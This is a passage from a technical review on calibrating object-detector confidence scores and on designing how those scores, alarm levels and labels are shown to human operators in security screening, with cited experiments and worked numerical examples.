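| 0.75 | 100 | 48 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The raw scores are too high by 0.18 on average. The corrected scores fit these 500 detections almost perfectly, but the method used the same detections to compute them, so the developer needs a third set of images to find out how well the correction works.

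Fitting the correction to the detector's own training images would be worse. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) explains that if a model separates all its training examples correctly, isotonic regression can output only 0 or 1. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that even with held-out data, the lowest and highest levels can be exactly 0 or 1. If the 12 highest-scored held-out detections are all real guns, every later detection in that range gets a score of 1.00. Because 12 out of 12 is still compatible with a true rate of about 78%, a designer should cap the displayed scores.

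Other methods fit a smooth curve. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, T, chosen to fit the held-out data. With T = 2, a raw score of 0.94 becomes σ(2.75 / 2) = 0.80. Platt scaling uses two numbers:

corrected score = σ(a × z + b)

Temperature scaling on a single logit always leaves a score of 0.50 unchanged, even if only 30% of those detections are right. Platt scaling's extra term b matters for detectors because it can move the whole curve down. Kuzucu and colleagues found that adding this term clearly improved calibration. Platt scaling is also a sensible choice when held-out detections are scarce, since it has only two numbers to estimate.

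Kuzucu and colleagues tested these simple corrections on Deformable DETR, a detector of everyday objects. Isotonic regression reduced its D-ECE from 12.8% to 1.3%, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.9%, with almost no change in the detector's accuracy. The best of the methods that build calibration into training reached only 8.7%. An organisation that buys a detector can therefore correct its scores without access to the model's internals.

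The labels in the held-out set have to come from the images. In *Multi-Domain Calibration Framework for SAR-XAI*, a study of search-and-rescue robots, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues avoided manual labelling by deriving labels from file names. In their synthetic videos, for example, a frame counted as positive if its number was divisible by three. They report that calibration cut the average D-ECE from 0.93 to 0.14. But a score computed without the images could do as well on such labels, so the result doesn't show that the scores correspond to real victims.

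### Calibrated but useless

A detector that gives every detection a score of 0.75 is perfectly calibrated if 75% of its detections are real. Its D-ECE is 0, yet an operator who sees 200 detections with that score has no reason to check one before another. A developer therefore also has to measure discrimination.

A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct detection scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant score has an AUC of 0.50, the same as random scores. A score that ranks every correct detection above every wrong one has an AUC of 1.

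AUC also helps explain why confidence displays helped pilots but not students in the experiments described earlier. The labels shown to students in the vehicle task were perfectly calibrated but had an AUC of only 0.70. The icing aid's reported accuracies imply an AUC of about 0.82, so the pilots' display separated good advice from bad more clearly.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows this problem in practice. On some of its datasets, the AI's confidence when right overlapped heavily with its confidence when wrong. An average calibration error doesn't reveal this overlap, but a developer can see it by plotting the scores of correct and wrong detections separately.

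The methods in the previous section can't fix poor discrimination, because they never move a lower-scored detection above a higher-scored one. Isotonic regression can reduce discrimination a little when it gives different scores the same value. A buyer choosing between two detectors with similar accuracy should therefore prefer the one with better discrimination and correct its calibration afterwards.

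### What helps a human partner

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested how much discrimination helps people. Each of their 110 participants watched 100 three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and could then revise their own. They learned the correct answer after every trial. Their initial answers were right 55% of the time on average.

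Participants worked with one of five AIs, four of which were equally accurate but differed in how well their scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers also derived a formula for the best possible result. If a person is always right with probability h, the AI is right with probability θ, and the AI's scores for right and wrong answers are d standard deviations apart on the logit scale, the person's final accuracy is

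h × [θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = [logit(h) − logit(θ)] / d − d / 2. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, logit(x) is ln[x / (1 − x)], and AUC = Φ(d / √2). The first part covers cases where the AI's score is low and the person keeps their own answer. The second covers cases where the person takes a correct answer from the AI. The table compares participants' results with the formula, using h = 0.55. When the AUC is 0.50, the best policy is simply to follow the AI.

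| AI accuracy | AUC | Final accuracy in the formula | Final accuracy of participants |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, better discrimination raised people's final accuracy from 67% to 78%. People also did significantly better with the less accurate AI in the last row than with the more accurate AIs whose AUC was 0.89 or lower. An operator can therefore be better off with a detector that makes more mistakes but gives them low scores than with one that makes fewer mistakes but gives them high scores.

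An alert room would probably gain less, because with an AUC of 0.99, a threshold could remove most of a detector's errors without an operator. In the dot task, people still had to find the right colour when the score was low. The benefit also depends on people being able to judge the doubtful cases. Li and Steyvers note that someone who does no better than chance should always follow the AI, whatever its discrimination.

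The experiment varied discrimination but didn't compare its value with that of calibration. Participants learned after each trial whether the AI had been right, so they could discover what a score of 80 meant even if it was inaccurate. An operator who rarely learns the outcome has to assume the score is accurate. This suggests that good discrimination makes better decisions possible, but that an operator without feedback also needs calibration to know when a score is low enough to justify a check.

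*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) recommends measuring both, along with accuracy and how often people agree with the AI. It adds that a person's ability to override wrong outputs doesn't depend on confidence discrimination alone.

### Fitting scores to the operator's own confidence

Even a calibrated score can mislead an operator who combines it with what they see. Suppose 100 detections have a score of 0.70, and 70 are real. The operator feels fairly sure about 50 of them, of which 30 are real, and unsure about the other 50, of which 40 are real. In this group, the detections the operator feels surer about are less likely to be real. An operator who sensibly trusts a detection more when they and the AI are both confident will make avoidable mistakes.

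*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proposes using multicalibration to calibrate the scores separately for each level of the person's own confidence. In the example, the score would become 0.60 for the detections the operator felt sure about and 0.80 for the others.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with 703 people and a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers biased which cards each group saw, so that participants' confidence agreed with the AI's scores more in some groups than in others.

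Participants whose first guess wasn't the best one ended with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the least aligned group. Calibration alone therefore didn't determine how useful the AI was. But the groups also saw differently biased cards, and a designer can't arrange the evidence an operator sees. A fourth group is a fairer guide because it saw the same biased cards as the least aligned group but had multicalibrated scores. It improved on that group's result by only about two points.

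*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment makes it possible to learn the best decision policy more efficiently. For urgent detections, though, collecting the data seems too demanding at present, because a developer would have to ask operators how sure they are before showing them a score. It makes more sense to correct the scores first for box size or image quality, which the software can measure by itself.

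### When the scores are too high or too low

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when people get badly calibrated scores. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered first, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

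In the first experiment, 126 people did ten practice tasks without learning the correct answers. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem. Most thought the scores were about right, and trust in the AI didn't differ significantly between the groups.

Their behaviour did differ. The rate of misuse (over-reliance) was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the calibrated one. The rate of disuse (under-reliance) was 83% with the underconfident AI and 73% with the calibrated one. People gained less accuracy from either miscalibrated AI than from the calibrated one. An error of ten percentage points in the average score was enough to cause this.

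In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers disclosed whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants also got feedback after each practice task and a summary of the AI's accuracy. About three-quarters of those with a badly calibrated AI now recognised the problem, but their results hardly improved.

| AI's average confidence | Adoption rate, no disclosure | Adoption rate, disclosure | Accuracy gain, no disclosure | Accuracy gain, disclosure |
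|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Disclosure reduced misuse of the overconfident AI from 41% to 32%, but increased disuse from 73% to 80%. People trusted both its scores and its answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before. None of the small improvements in accuracy gain was statistically significant.

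The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the feedback, and ten practice tasks gave people little time to learn how far to adjust each score. Recognising a city is also a less serious task than confirming a weapon, and Li and colleagues caution that people may behave differently when the stakes are high. Still, the results are a good reason to correct the score itself. Operators who are only told that the system tends to be overconfident have to work out the correction themselves, and they may discount correct detections too.

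Li and colleagues also ask whether developers should be allowed to distort scores to improve people's decisions. A developer might lower the scores of gun detections so that operators check more of them. Requiring operators to check every gun alert would have the same effect, and they could still take the scores at face value.

### Scores under changed conditions

A score that is accurate in one place can be badly wrong in another because the target is rarer there. Suppose a baggage aid marks 90% of bags that contain a weapon (its recall) and 5% of bags that don't (its false alarm rate). The table shows the results for 10,000 bags.

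| | 10% contain a weapon | 1% contain a weapon |
|---|---:|---:|
| Marked bags with a weapon | 900 | 90 |
| Marked bags without a weapon | 450 | 495 |
| Share of marked bags with a weapon | 67% | 15% |

The aid performs equally well in both columns, but when weapons are rare, there are many more harmless bags for it to mark by mistake. Test data often contain a far higher proportion of weapons than real queues do, so a score calibrated on that data will be too high in real use.

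If only the prevalence changes, from π₁ to π₂, a developer can correct each score by converting it to odds, s / (1 − s), and multiplying by

[π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

Going from 10% to 1% divides the odds by 11. A score of 0.94 has odds of about 15.7, which fall to 1.42, so the corrected score is 0.59. An operator who still saw 0.94 would be far too confident in the mark.

Dividing the odds by a constant subtracts a constant from the logit. Platt scaling can do this with its term b, but temperature scaling can't. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) studies models whose training data leave out many of the common harmless cases, which makes the models greatly overestimate the chance of the rare event. The paper proves that Platt scaling can't fully correct even an otherwise perfect model if its input is the predicted probability instead of the logit.

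Weather, cameras and unfamiliar objects can change the scores less predictably. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on ordinary images and then tested it under other conditions. They measured calibration error by comparing the scores with how closely the boxes overlapped the objects.

| Test images | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Street scenes | 20.3% | 9.0% |
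| Foggy street scenes | 18.5% | 10.0% |
| Street scenes with image corruption | 21.4% | 16.4% |
| Everyday objects | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Everyday objects from another dataset | 16.4% | 17.2% |

The correction held up well in fog and still helped with corrupted images, but it made the scores slightly worse on photographs from another source. Fitting the correction to the wrong data can also make scores worse. When Kuzucu and colleagues used held-out images from another dataset to correct Deformable DETR, its D-ECE rose from 12.8% without correction to 14.2% with it.

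Developers should therefore collect held-out images from the cameras and places where operators will use the system. For a school gun detector, that probably means staged tests, since real guns are rare. Guns will be far more common in the tests than on a normal day, so the developer must also apply the prevalence correction. Conditions will keep changing after installation, so the scores need checking in service too.

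### Missed objects and misplaced boxes

No correction can give a score to an object the detector missed. Küppers and colleagues chose precision for the D-ECE, which leaves out missed objects, partly because those objects have no score to compare with the truth. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists the same weakness for three later detector measures. Argüello Ron and colleagues describe the D-ECE as including missed objects, but the formula they give contains only precision and confidence. Even when a detector has a low D-ECE, a buyer should ask for its recall.

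Missed objects can outnumber false detections even with a strong detector. In Kuzucu and colleagues' tests, a detector called Co-DETR found 77.3% of the objects with a precision of 89.9%. For every 1,000 objects, that means about 773 correct detections, 87 false detections and 227 missed objects. An operator who judged every detection perfectly would catch the 87 false ones but have no prompt to look for the 227 missed objects.

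A display can instead warn about the whole scene. *Towards Building Self-aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) argues that a detector should estimate its uncertainty for each image, so it can flag a scene for a person when its detections are likely to be unreliable. A warning that glare covers half the frame would give an operator a reason to search that half even if the detector has marked nothing there.

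A high class score doesn't mean the box is in the right place either, which is why Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues coloured the edges separately. Kuzucu and colleagues' results show how hard it is to express confidence in both class and position in one number. When they used isotonic regression to make the score match the chance of a correct detection, the D-ECE fell from 12.8% to 1.3%, but an error measure that includes box position rose from 13.2% to 15.7%. When they fitted the score to that measure instead, its error fell to 8.9%, but the D-ECE was still 10.2%. For an operator who only has to accept or reject detections, the score should give the chance that the object is real, and the display can show doubt about position separately.

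Whether a misplaced box does harm depends on the task. In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024) asked people to count animals in 30 aquarium photographs, with about 36 people in each of seven conditions. They altered correct boxes to introduce one kind of error at a time: they shifted the boxes until the overlap with the correct position was 0.5, doubled the number of boxes by adding false ones, or removed half of them. They also tried replacing each box with a small dot at its centre.

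| Marks on the image | Average counting error | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3.7 | 18.6 s |
| Correct boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 s |
| Shifted boxes | 1.3 | 29.7 s |
| Added false boxes | 2.5 | 21.9 s |
| Half the boxes missing | 2.2 | 17.9 s |
| Correct dots | 0.7 | 15.8 s |
| Shifted dots | 1.5 | 18.5 s |

Shifted boxes didn't significantly affect accuracy or trust, but people took almost 13 seconds longer per image than with correct boxes. That would be a serious delay in counter-drone work. False and missing boxes significantly increased counting errors and also affected trust. Dots worked better than boxes, probably because overlapping boxes clutter a crowded tank, but a dot might hide a gun only a few pixels wide.

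When half the boxes were missing, people made more mistakes than with correct boxes but didn't take significantly longer. Participants saw no confidence scores. Accurate scores might have helped them dismiss the false boxes, but wouldn't have helped them find the unmarked animals. If operators are also responsible for finding what the detector missed, they need time to search the rest of the image as well as time to check its detections.

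## Number, word, colour or alarm level

A calibrated score of 0.60 can appear on the screen as a percentage, the word "possible", an amber box or a place in a ranked list. Most experiments on this choice concern alarms, whose designers have long had to decide between an on-off signal and one with several levels.

### Alarms with more than two levels

A binary alarm has one threshold and goes off whenever the evidence exceeds it. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, has at least two, so strong evidence triggers an "alarm" and weaker evidence only a "warning". Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Participants did a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a display indicated a "signal", and a simulated monitoring system gave them the likelihood of a signal.

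Sorkin and colleagues concluded that graded alarms can help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to attentional load, but only four people took part in their study. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports that the graded alarm improved judgements of the numbers when tracking was difficult and had no effect on the tracking itself.

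Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, ran a larger test with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did subtractions to order chemicals. Every 8 seconds, an aid also judged whether a container of the finished product was faulty, and the participant decided whether to repair it. Half the participants had a binary alarm, which gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. The others had a graded alarm, which divided the same alerts into 16 red alarms, 14 of them correct, and 52 amber warnings, most of them false. Half of each group could also open an image that showed for certain whether the container was faulty.

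| Response | Binary alerts | Graded: alarms | Graded: warnings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repaired, no image available | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Repaired without opening the image | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Opened the image first | 92% | 37% | 92% |

People with the graded alarm made fewer wrong decisions than people with the binary one when they couldn't open the image. When they could, both groups made equally few wrong decisions, but going by the percentages, people made about 54 checks per 100 containers with the graded alarm and 63 with the binary one. People with the graded alarm also completed more chemical orders, whether or not they could open the image. Bustamante and Bliss (2005) found that people with a graded alarm responded to more true alarms and fewer false ones, especially when their workload was high.

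The levels helped because each one justified a different response. In *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) used nearly the same settings and report that 43% of all alerts were correct, with 88% correct for alarms and 29% for warnings. Participants lost as many points for a needless repair as for a missed fault. With the binary alarm and no image, the best policy was therefore to ignore all 68 alerts and miss about 29 faulty containers. With the graded alarm, people could repair after alarms and ignore warnings, making about 17 errors. In the vehicle task described earlier, however, accepting was the better policy at both confidence levels.

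### When extra levels don't help

Zirk and colleagues compared four alarms: two binary ones, with a low and a higher threshold, and two graded ones, with three and four levels, counting "no alert" as a level. The 59 participants could not verify the alerts. The binary alarm with the higher threshold gave the best sensitivity and the fewest missed faults.

This is surprising, because that alarm itself missed more faults. The published rates imply that it missed about 7 of 30 faulty containers, compared with 1 for the low-threshold alarm. But participants followed all of its alerts, 69% of which were correct. People often respond to a less accurate alarm only about as often as it is right. Someone who responded to a random 43% of the low-threshold alerts would miss about 18 faults.

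Of the 14 people with the four-level alarm, 10 ignored nearly all the weakest warnings, and half responded to nearly all the stronger ones. Many in effect treated the four levels as two. A designer who adds a level should therefore be able to say what the operator will do differently when it appears.

Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from adding a third, middle alarm level for close calls. In two experiments, each with 12 student pilots, the pilots kept a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would pass too close. An aid marked conflicts by colour or voice, with or without the middle level. The middle level didn't improve detection, and in the first experiment average tracking error was 282 with it and 265 without it.

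About half of the middle-level alerts were real conflicts, so a pilot who saw one still had to check the traffic display. Wiczorek and Manzey also question whether the system was a likelihood alarm, because its levels indicated how far apart the aircraft would pass.

### Graded alarms for metro baggage

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested three kinds of advice in simulated metro security. A binary alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe". A graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe". The third kind, automated decision, hid every image the system classified as safe. Each participant did 100 trials with each kind of advice and had 9 seconds per image. The system was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

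With the binary alarm, sensitivity rose as the aid became more reliable, and at 90% reliability it was about 11% higher than the aid's own sensitivity. With the graded alarm, sensitivity fell at 90% reliability to a d′ of 1.87, well below the aid's 2.56. Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable aids and binary alarms or automated decisions for highly reliable ones.

The evidence for this advice is thin. Zhou recruited 21 people but had 18 usable datasets, six for each reliability level, and explains only one of the three exclusions. The two alarms differed significantly only at 90% reliability, so the experiment doesn't show that a graded alarm is better for a less reliable aid. Zhou didn't compare detection performance in the automated mode with the other two modes, because hiding images changes the task.

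The planned message frequencies suggest one reason for the poor result at 90%.

| Message | Images per 100, 70% reliable aid | Share with a forbidden item | Images per 100, 90% reliable aid | Share with a forbidden item |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Danger | 13 | 69% | 27 | 89% |
| Warning | 29 | 41% | 7 | 43% |
| Possible safe | 35 | 20% | 9 | 22% |
| Safe | 23 | 9% | 57 | 2% |

With the more reliable aid, the two middle messages appeared on only 16% of images, so participants had little practice with them and little to gain. The wording may also have misled people, since about one in five bags marked "Possible safe" contained a forbidden item. "Danger" also meant different things in the two formats, and every participant used both. At 90% reliability, it was right 89% of the time in the graded alarm and 79% of the time in the binary one. But with six people in a group, chance could account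 for much of the drop.

### Ratings, ratios and words

Bartlett and McCarley (2017) used a simpler task in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*. People judged whether an image of random coloured dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. They did about equally well whether the aid gave only its answer or also estimated how strong its evidence was.

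In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) then varied the form of that estimate. Some participants saw a raw signal value or a confidence rating. Others saw a likelihood ratio, which states how many times more probable the evidence is if one answer is correct than if the other is. A further experiment used words, with or without a spatial display. Performance was similar in every format and well below what people could have achieved with the aid.

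To measure the shortfall, Bartlett and McCarley compared people with several models of how a person might combine their own judgement with the aid's. The best possible method weights each source by its sensitivity, which gives

d′(team) = √[d′(person)² + d′(aid)²]

The coin-flip model, which picks one of the two answers at random when the person and the aid disagree, is much less efficient. The table applies these ideas to an invented person who is right 80% of the time when working alone. It assumes that both answers are equally common and that the person and the aid err independently.

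| Way of using the aid | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Coin flip when they disagree | 86.5% |
| Always accept the aid's answer | 93.0% |
| Best use of the answer alone | 93.9% |
| Best use of the answer and its strength | 95.5% |

Knowing the strength of the evidence adds at most 1.6 percentage points here, while settling disagreements with the aid by coin flip loses 6.5 points compared with always accepting its advice. Participants came closest to the two least efficient models. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance* found that the coin-flip model was the closest match in a more realistic search task with a binary aid. So people lost far more by overruling good advice than they could have gained from a better format, and no format stopped them from overruling it.

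Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, tested people with aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. People came closer to ideal performance with the less accurate aids, but only because the best way to use a very poor aid is to ignore it.

### Why the results differ

In the chemical plant, people could act on the alarm level alone, and they spent any time they saved on another task. In the dot task, people saw the evidence themselves and had to weigh the aid's confidence against their own impression, which is hard to do well. They also had no second task that a quicker decision could have helped.

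Graded cues have also helped people who had many places to search. Bartlett and McCarley cite an experiment by St. John and Manes (2002) in which people did better with a visual search aid that ranked possible target locations on several levels than with binary cues. A graded cue can guide the order of a search even if it doesn't help with the final judgement.

This matches the earlier contrast between the annotators, who could shift their effort to doubtful boxes, and the participants in the vehicle task, who couldn't. The explanation is still tentative, because the alarm experiments also differed in how reliable the aid was and how often targets appeared.

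### Choosing a form

None of these experiments timed how long people took to read each form, so the entries on reading effort below are judgements.

| Form | Reading effort | Information lost | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Low for one detection, higher for comparing many | Almost none | "94%" taken as the chance of a real threat, even when the gun may be a stage prop |
| Category word | Low | Differences within a category | "Possible" taken as 20% by one operator and 60% by another |
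| Colour | Very low, even across a crowded screen | Differences within a shade | Red taken as danger when it means doubt |
| Rank | Low for choosing what to check next | How likely any detection is to be right | The top item taken as serious when every score is low |

Operators can misread colours because different displays use them differently. In the virtual-reality drone experiment described earlier, red meant "target", while in the box-correction experiment it meant that the detector was unsure where an edge belonged. An operator who moved between those displays could easily mistake the detector's uncertainty for a sign of danger. Colour also needs a word or symbol beside it for operators who can't tell the colours apart.

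Categories lose the most information near their edges. If "high" covers scores from 0.80 to 1.00, operators can't tell a detection with a 20% chance of error from one with almost none, while scores of 0.79 and 0.81 look quite different because they fall in different categories. The boundaries should therefore fall where the operator's best response changes.

The earlier gun example gives two such points. With the values used there, accepting after a glance is best above 0.75, and rejecting without a check is best below about 0.18. The system could then hide detections below the lower point, and two visible levels would be enough for the others, one for detections to check and one for detections to accept.

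A sensible label would combine a word with its tested accuracy, such as "possible gun, 60%". The word is quick to read, and the number makes its meaning precise. When detections can wait, a list beside the image can rank them from most to least doubtful, but it should still show each score.

### What the cut-off hides

The lower boundary in that example is a display cut-off. In the notation of the checking rule, showing a detection for a check is worthwhile when

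s × (1 − r) × M > (1 − s) × (1 − q) × L + kt

The left side is the expected gain from finding a real object that would otherwise go unreported. The right side is the expected loss from accepting false marks despite the check, plus the loss from the time the check takes. If missing a gun were ten times as bad, the cut-off would fall from 0.18 to about 0.02. The rule assumes that nobody would find the object without the mark and that the operator has time for the check.

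When targets are rare, most marks are false, as in the earlier baggage example, and a low cut-off adds many more false marks. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that well under 1% of bags at airport checks contain a target. The next table applies signal detection theory to an invented aid with a d′ of 2 that screens 20,000 bags, 100 of which contain a weapon.

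| Weapons marked | Weapons missed | Harmless bags marked | Share of marks that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95 | 5 | 7,190 | 1.3% |
| 90 | 10 | 4,700 | 1.9% |
| 80 | 20 | 2,460 | 3.2% |
| 60 | 40 | 800 | 7.0% |

Moving the cut-off from the third row to the second marks ten more weapons and about 2,240 more harmless bags. Checking these extra marks takes about 75 minutes at 2 seconds each. A cut-off that works well in a laboratory where 30% of bags contain a weapon, as in Zhou's experiment, may therefore produce too many false marks at a real checkpoint.

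Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the alarm threshold should be high or low. Zirk and colleagues found fewer missed faults with the higher threshold, but Wickens and Colcombe found an advantage for the lower one. In their second experiment, the aid made 16 false alarms and 4 misses in 80 trials, instead of 10 of each. The pilots' sensitivity rose from 1.89 to 3.38, and their tracking also improved. Different pilots took part in the two experiments, and Wickens and Colcombe couldn't fully explain such a large gain.

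One likely reason for the disagreement is that the pilots could check the traffic themselves, and about 70% of the alerts were still right after the threshold fell. Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming the same benefit when most alerts are false. In a baggage-screening experiment for a thesis, Bartlett found no evidence that false alarms from a 95% reliable aid harmed performance more than its misses did. Designers can't rely on a general rule, so they have to test the cut-off with targets appearing at a realistic rate.

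Zhou's automated mode shows that a cut-off can hide forbidden items. At 70% reliability, it would remove 58 of every 100 images from view, along with 9 of the 30 forbidden items. At 90%, it would remove 66 images and 3 forbidden items. Participants in the 90% group gave this mode their highest trust ratings, although most of the differences weren't statistically significant. Marking weak detections faintly instead of hiding them may not solve this, because most people with Zirk and colleagues' four-level alarm ignored the weakest warnings.

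### Reporting a state or giving an order

An alert can also give operators an instruction. A status display reports what the aid has detected, such as "possible handgun, main entrance", while a command display says what to do, such as "lock the doors". In an experiment on in-flight icing, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine formed a baseline group.

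Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the icing. When the information was wrong, they did worse than the baseline group, especially with commands and in unfamiliar icing conditions. With only nine pilots in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain. But a pilot who follows a command can skip working out what is wrong with the aircraft, and so miss a step that might reveal an error. The McGuirl and Sarter display described earlier tackled the same problem by showing pilots when the aid's confidence was low.

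For detections, this favours labels that describe the evidence. "Danger" is close to an order, and a red box with that word may lead an operator to act before checking the detection. Commands make more sense once a person has confirmed the detection and the remaining steps follow a fixed procedure.

### Showing why the score is low

All these forms combine several kinds of doubt into one value. A sonar detection may score 0.60 because a rock and a mine look alike at that angle, or because the training data contain few images of that type of seabed. In the first case, checking the image again may settle the doubt. In the second, the score is less trustworthy, so the operator should rely more on their own experience.

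The University of Waterloo project described earlier is testing whether mine hunters and radiologists benefit from seeing such factors separately. The project, which has Defence Research and Development Canada as a partner, uses Ecological Interface Design, an approach that shows people the constraints and relationships in a work system so they can reason about unfamiliar situations. The researchers expect the extra detail to help experts judge when to trust the AI and when to rely on their own expertise, but the project description gives no results.

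A short cue such as "unfamiliar seabed" would be quick to read, and operators couldn't work it out from the image alone because they don't know what the training data contain. But if the software attached it to nearly every image in a new area, a single warning at the start of the survey would give operators the same information without taking up space beside each detection.

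## Testing the display with operators and checking it in service

Many of the experiments described so far used students or online volunteers. An organisation choosing a display can run its own comparison, with its own operators, detector and deadlines.

### Four displays, one set of images

The test needs four conditions, each of which adds one thing to the one before.

| Condition | What it shows, compared with the row above |
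|---|---|
| No aid | Starting point |
| Marks only | Whether the detector helps at all, and whether its marks draw attention away from unmarked objects |
| Marks and scores | What the score adds |
| Marks, scores and explanations | What the explanation adds to the score |

Operators working without an aid have no detections to accept or reject, so in every condition the tester counts the real objects operators report and the false reports they make.

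Suppose 24 operators each work through all four conditions in one session. In each block with the aid, 200 detections arrive, one every 5 seconds on average, so the block lasts about 17 minutes. The order of the conditions varies between operators, because people improve with practice and then get tired. Four batches of images rotate so that each batch appears equally often in each condition and no operator sees an image twice.

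Participants should be the people who will do the job, and they should keep up their other duties during the test, such as answering the radio, so that they have a use for any time the display saves. Detections should also arrive in bursts, as they do in service. Doroftei and colleagues report that evaluations of counter-drone systems recommend tens of tracks at once. If an operator runs out of time, the tester should record a timeout and count it as whatever the real system would do next, which may be to send the alert on.

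The error rate should match the workplace. In this invented block, one detection in ten is wrong.

| Score | Detections | Wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|
| About 0.95 | 160 | 8 |
| About 0.70 | 40 | 12 |

Another ten real objects appear without a mark, to test whether operators still search the image. The wrong detections should be the detector's own mistakes, from recordings made at the site. If a tester puts a "handgun" label on a random bag, operators will spot the error too easily, since nothing about the bag resembles a gun.

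A tester who wants more than eight confident errors should add confident correct detections in proportion. Otherwise, detections scored 0.95 would no longer be correct 95% of the time in the test, and operators would learn to distrust high scores that are reliable in service.

### When accuracy rises and operators catch fewer errors

The next table shows an invented result for an average operator with two of the displays.

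| | Marks and scores | Marks, scores and explanations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct detections accepted | 153 of 180 (85%) | 171 of 180 (95%) |
| Wrong detections rejected | 14 of 20 (70%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Right decisions overall | 167 of 200 (83.5%) | 181 of 200 (90.5%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Response bias, c | −0.26 | −0.82 |

Explanations raise accuracy by seven percentage points, but operators catch four fewer errors. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell correct detections from wrong ones, hardly changes. They have mostly become more willing to agree with the AI, which raises accuracy in a test where 90% of detections are correct.

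Explanations could still be the better choice here. With them, operators accept four more wrong detections but reject 18 fewer correct ones. Explanations do more harm than good only if accepting a wrong detection is more than 4.5 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. An organisation should decide how much more harmful it is before the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick a ratio that favours the display it already likes.

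The tester should also report hit rates and correct rejection rates for each score band, since the totals can hide opposite changes, as they did in the vehicle-selection experiment. The tester should report decision times for the slowest tenth of cases as well as the median, since other alerts queue behind a slow decision. Operators can rate their workload after each block, and their performance on the radio gives a second measure that doesn't rely on their own ratings.

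Trust ratings are a poor substitute for these measures. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, found that telling people whether each decision was right improved their sensitivity with a good aid but did not change their trust in it. Trust ratings alone would not have shown the improvement.

### How many errors a trial needs

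Twenty errors are too few to judge one operator by. If an operator catches 14 of them, the catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%.

Small trials of a display have the same problem. Suppose a vendor shows each of two displays to five operators, who each judge 50 detections per display. If one detection in ten is wrong, only 25 of the 250 judgements for each display involve wrong detections. The difference between the displays in how often operators reject wrong detections has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points either way, so the trial could easily miss a large benefit or a large harm.

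| Judgements of errors per display | How a test could get them | Margin on the difference |
|---:|---|---:|
| 25 | 5 operators, 50 detections each | ±26 points |
| 192 | 24 operators, confident errors only | ±10 points |
| 480 | 24 operators, all errors | ±6 points |
| 768 | 24 operators, confident errors only, four sessions | ±5 points |

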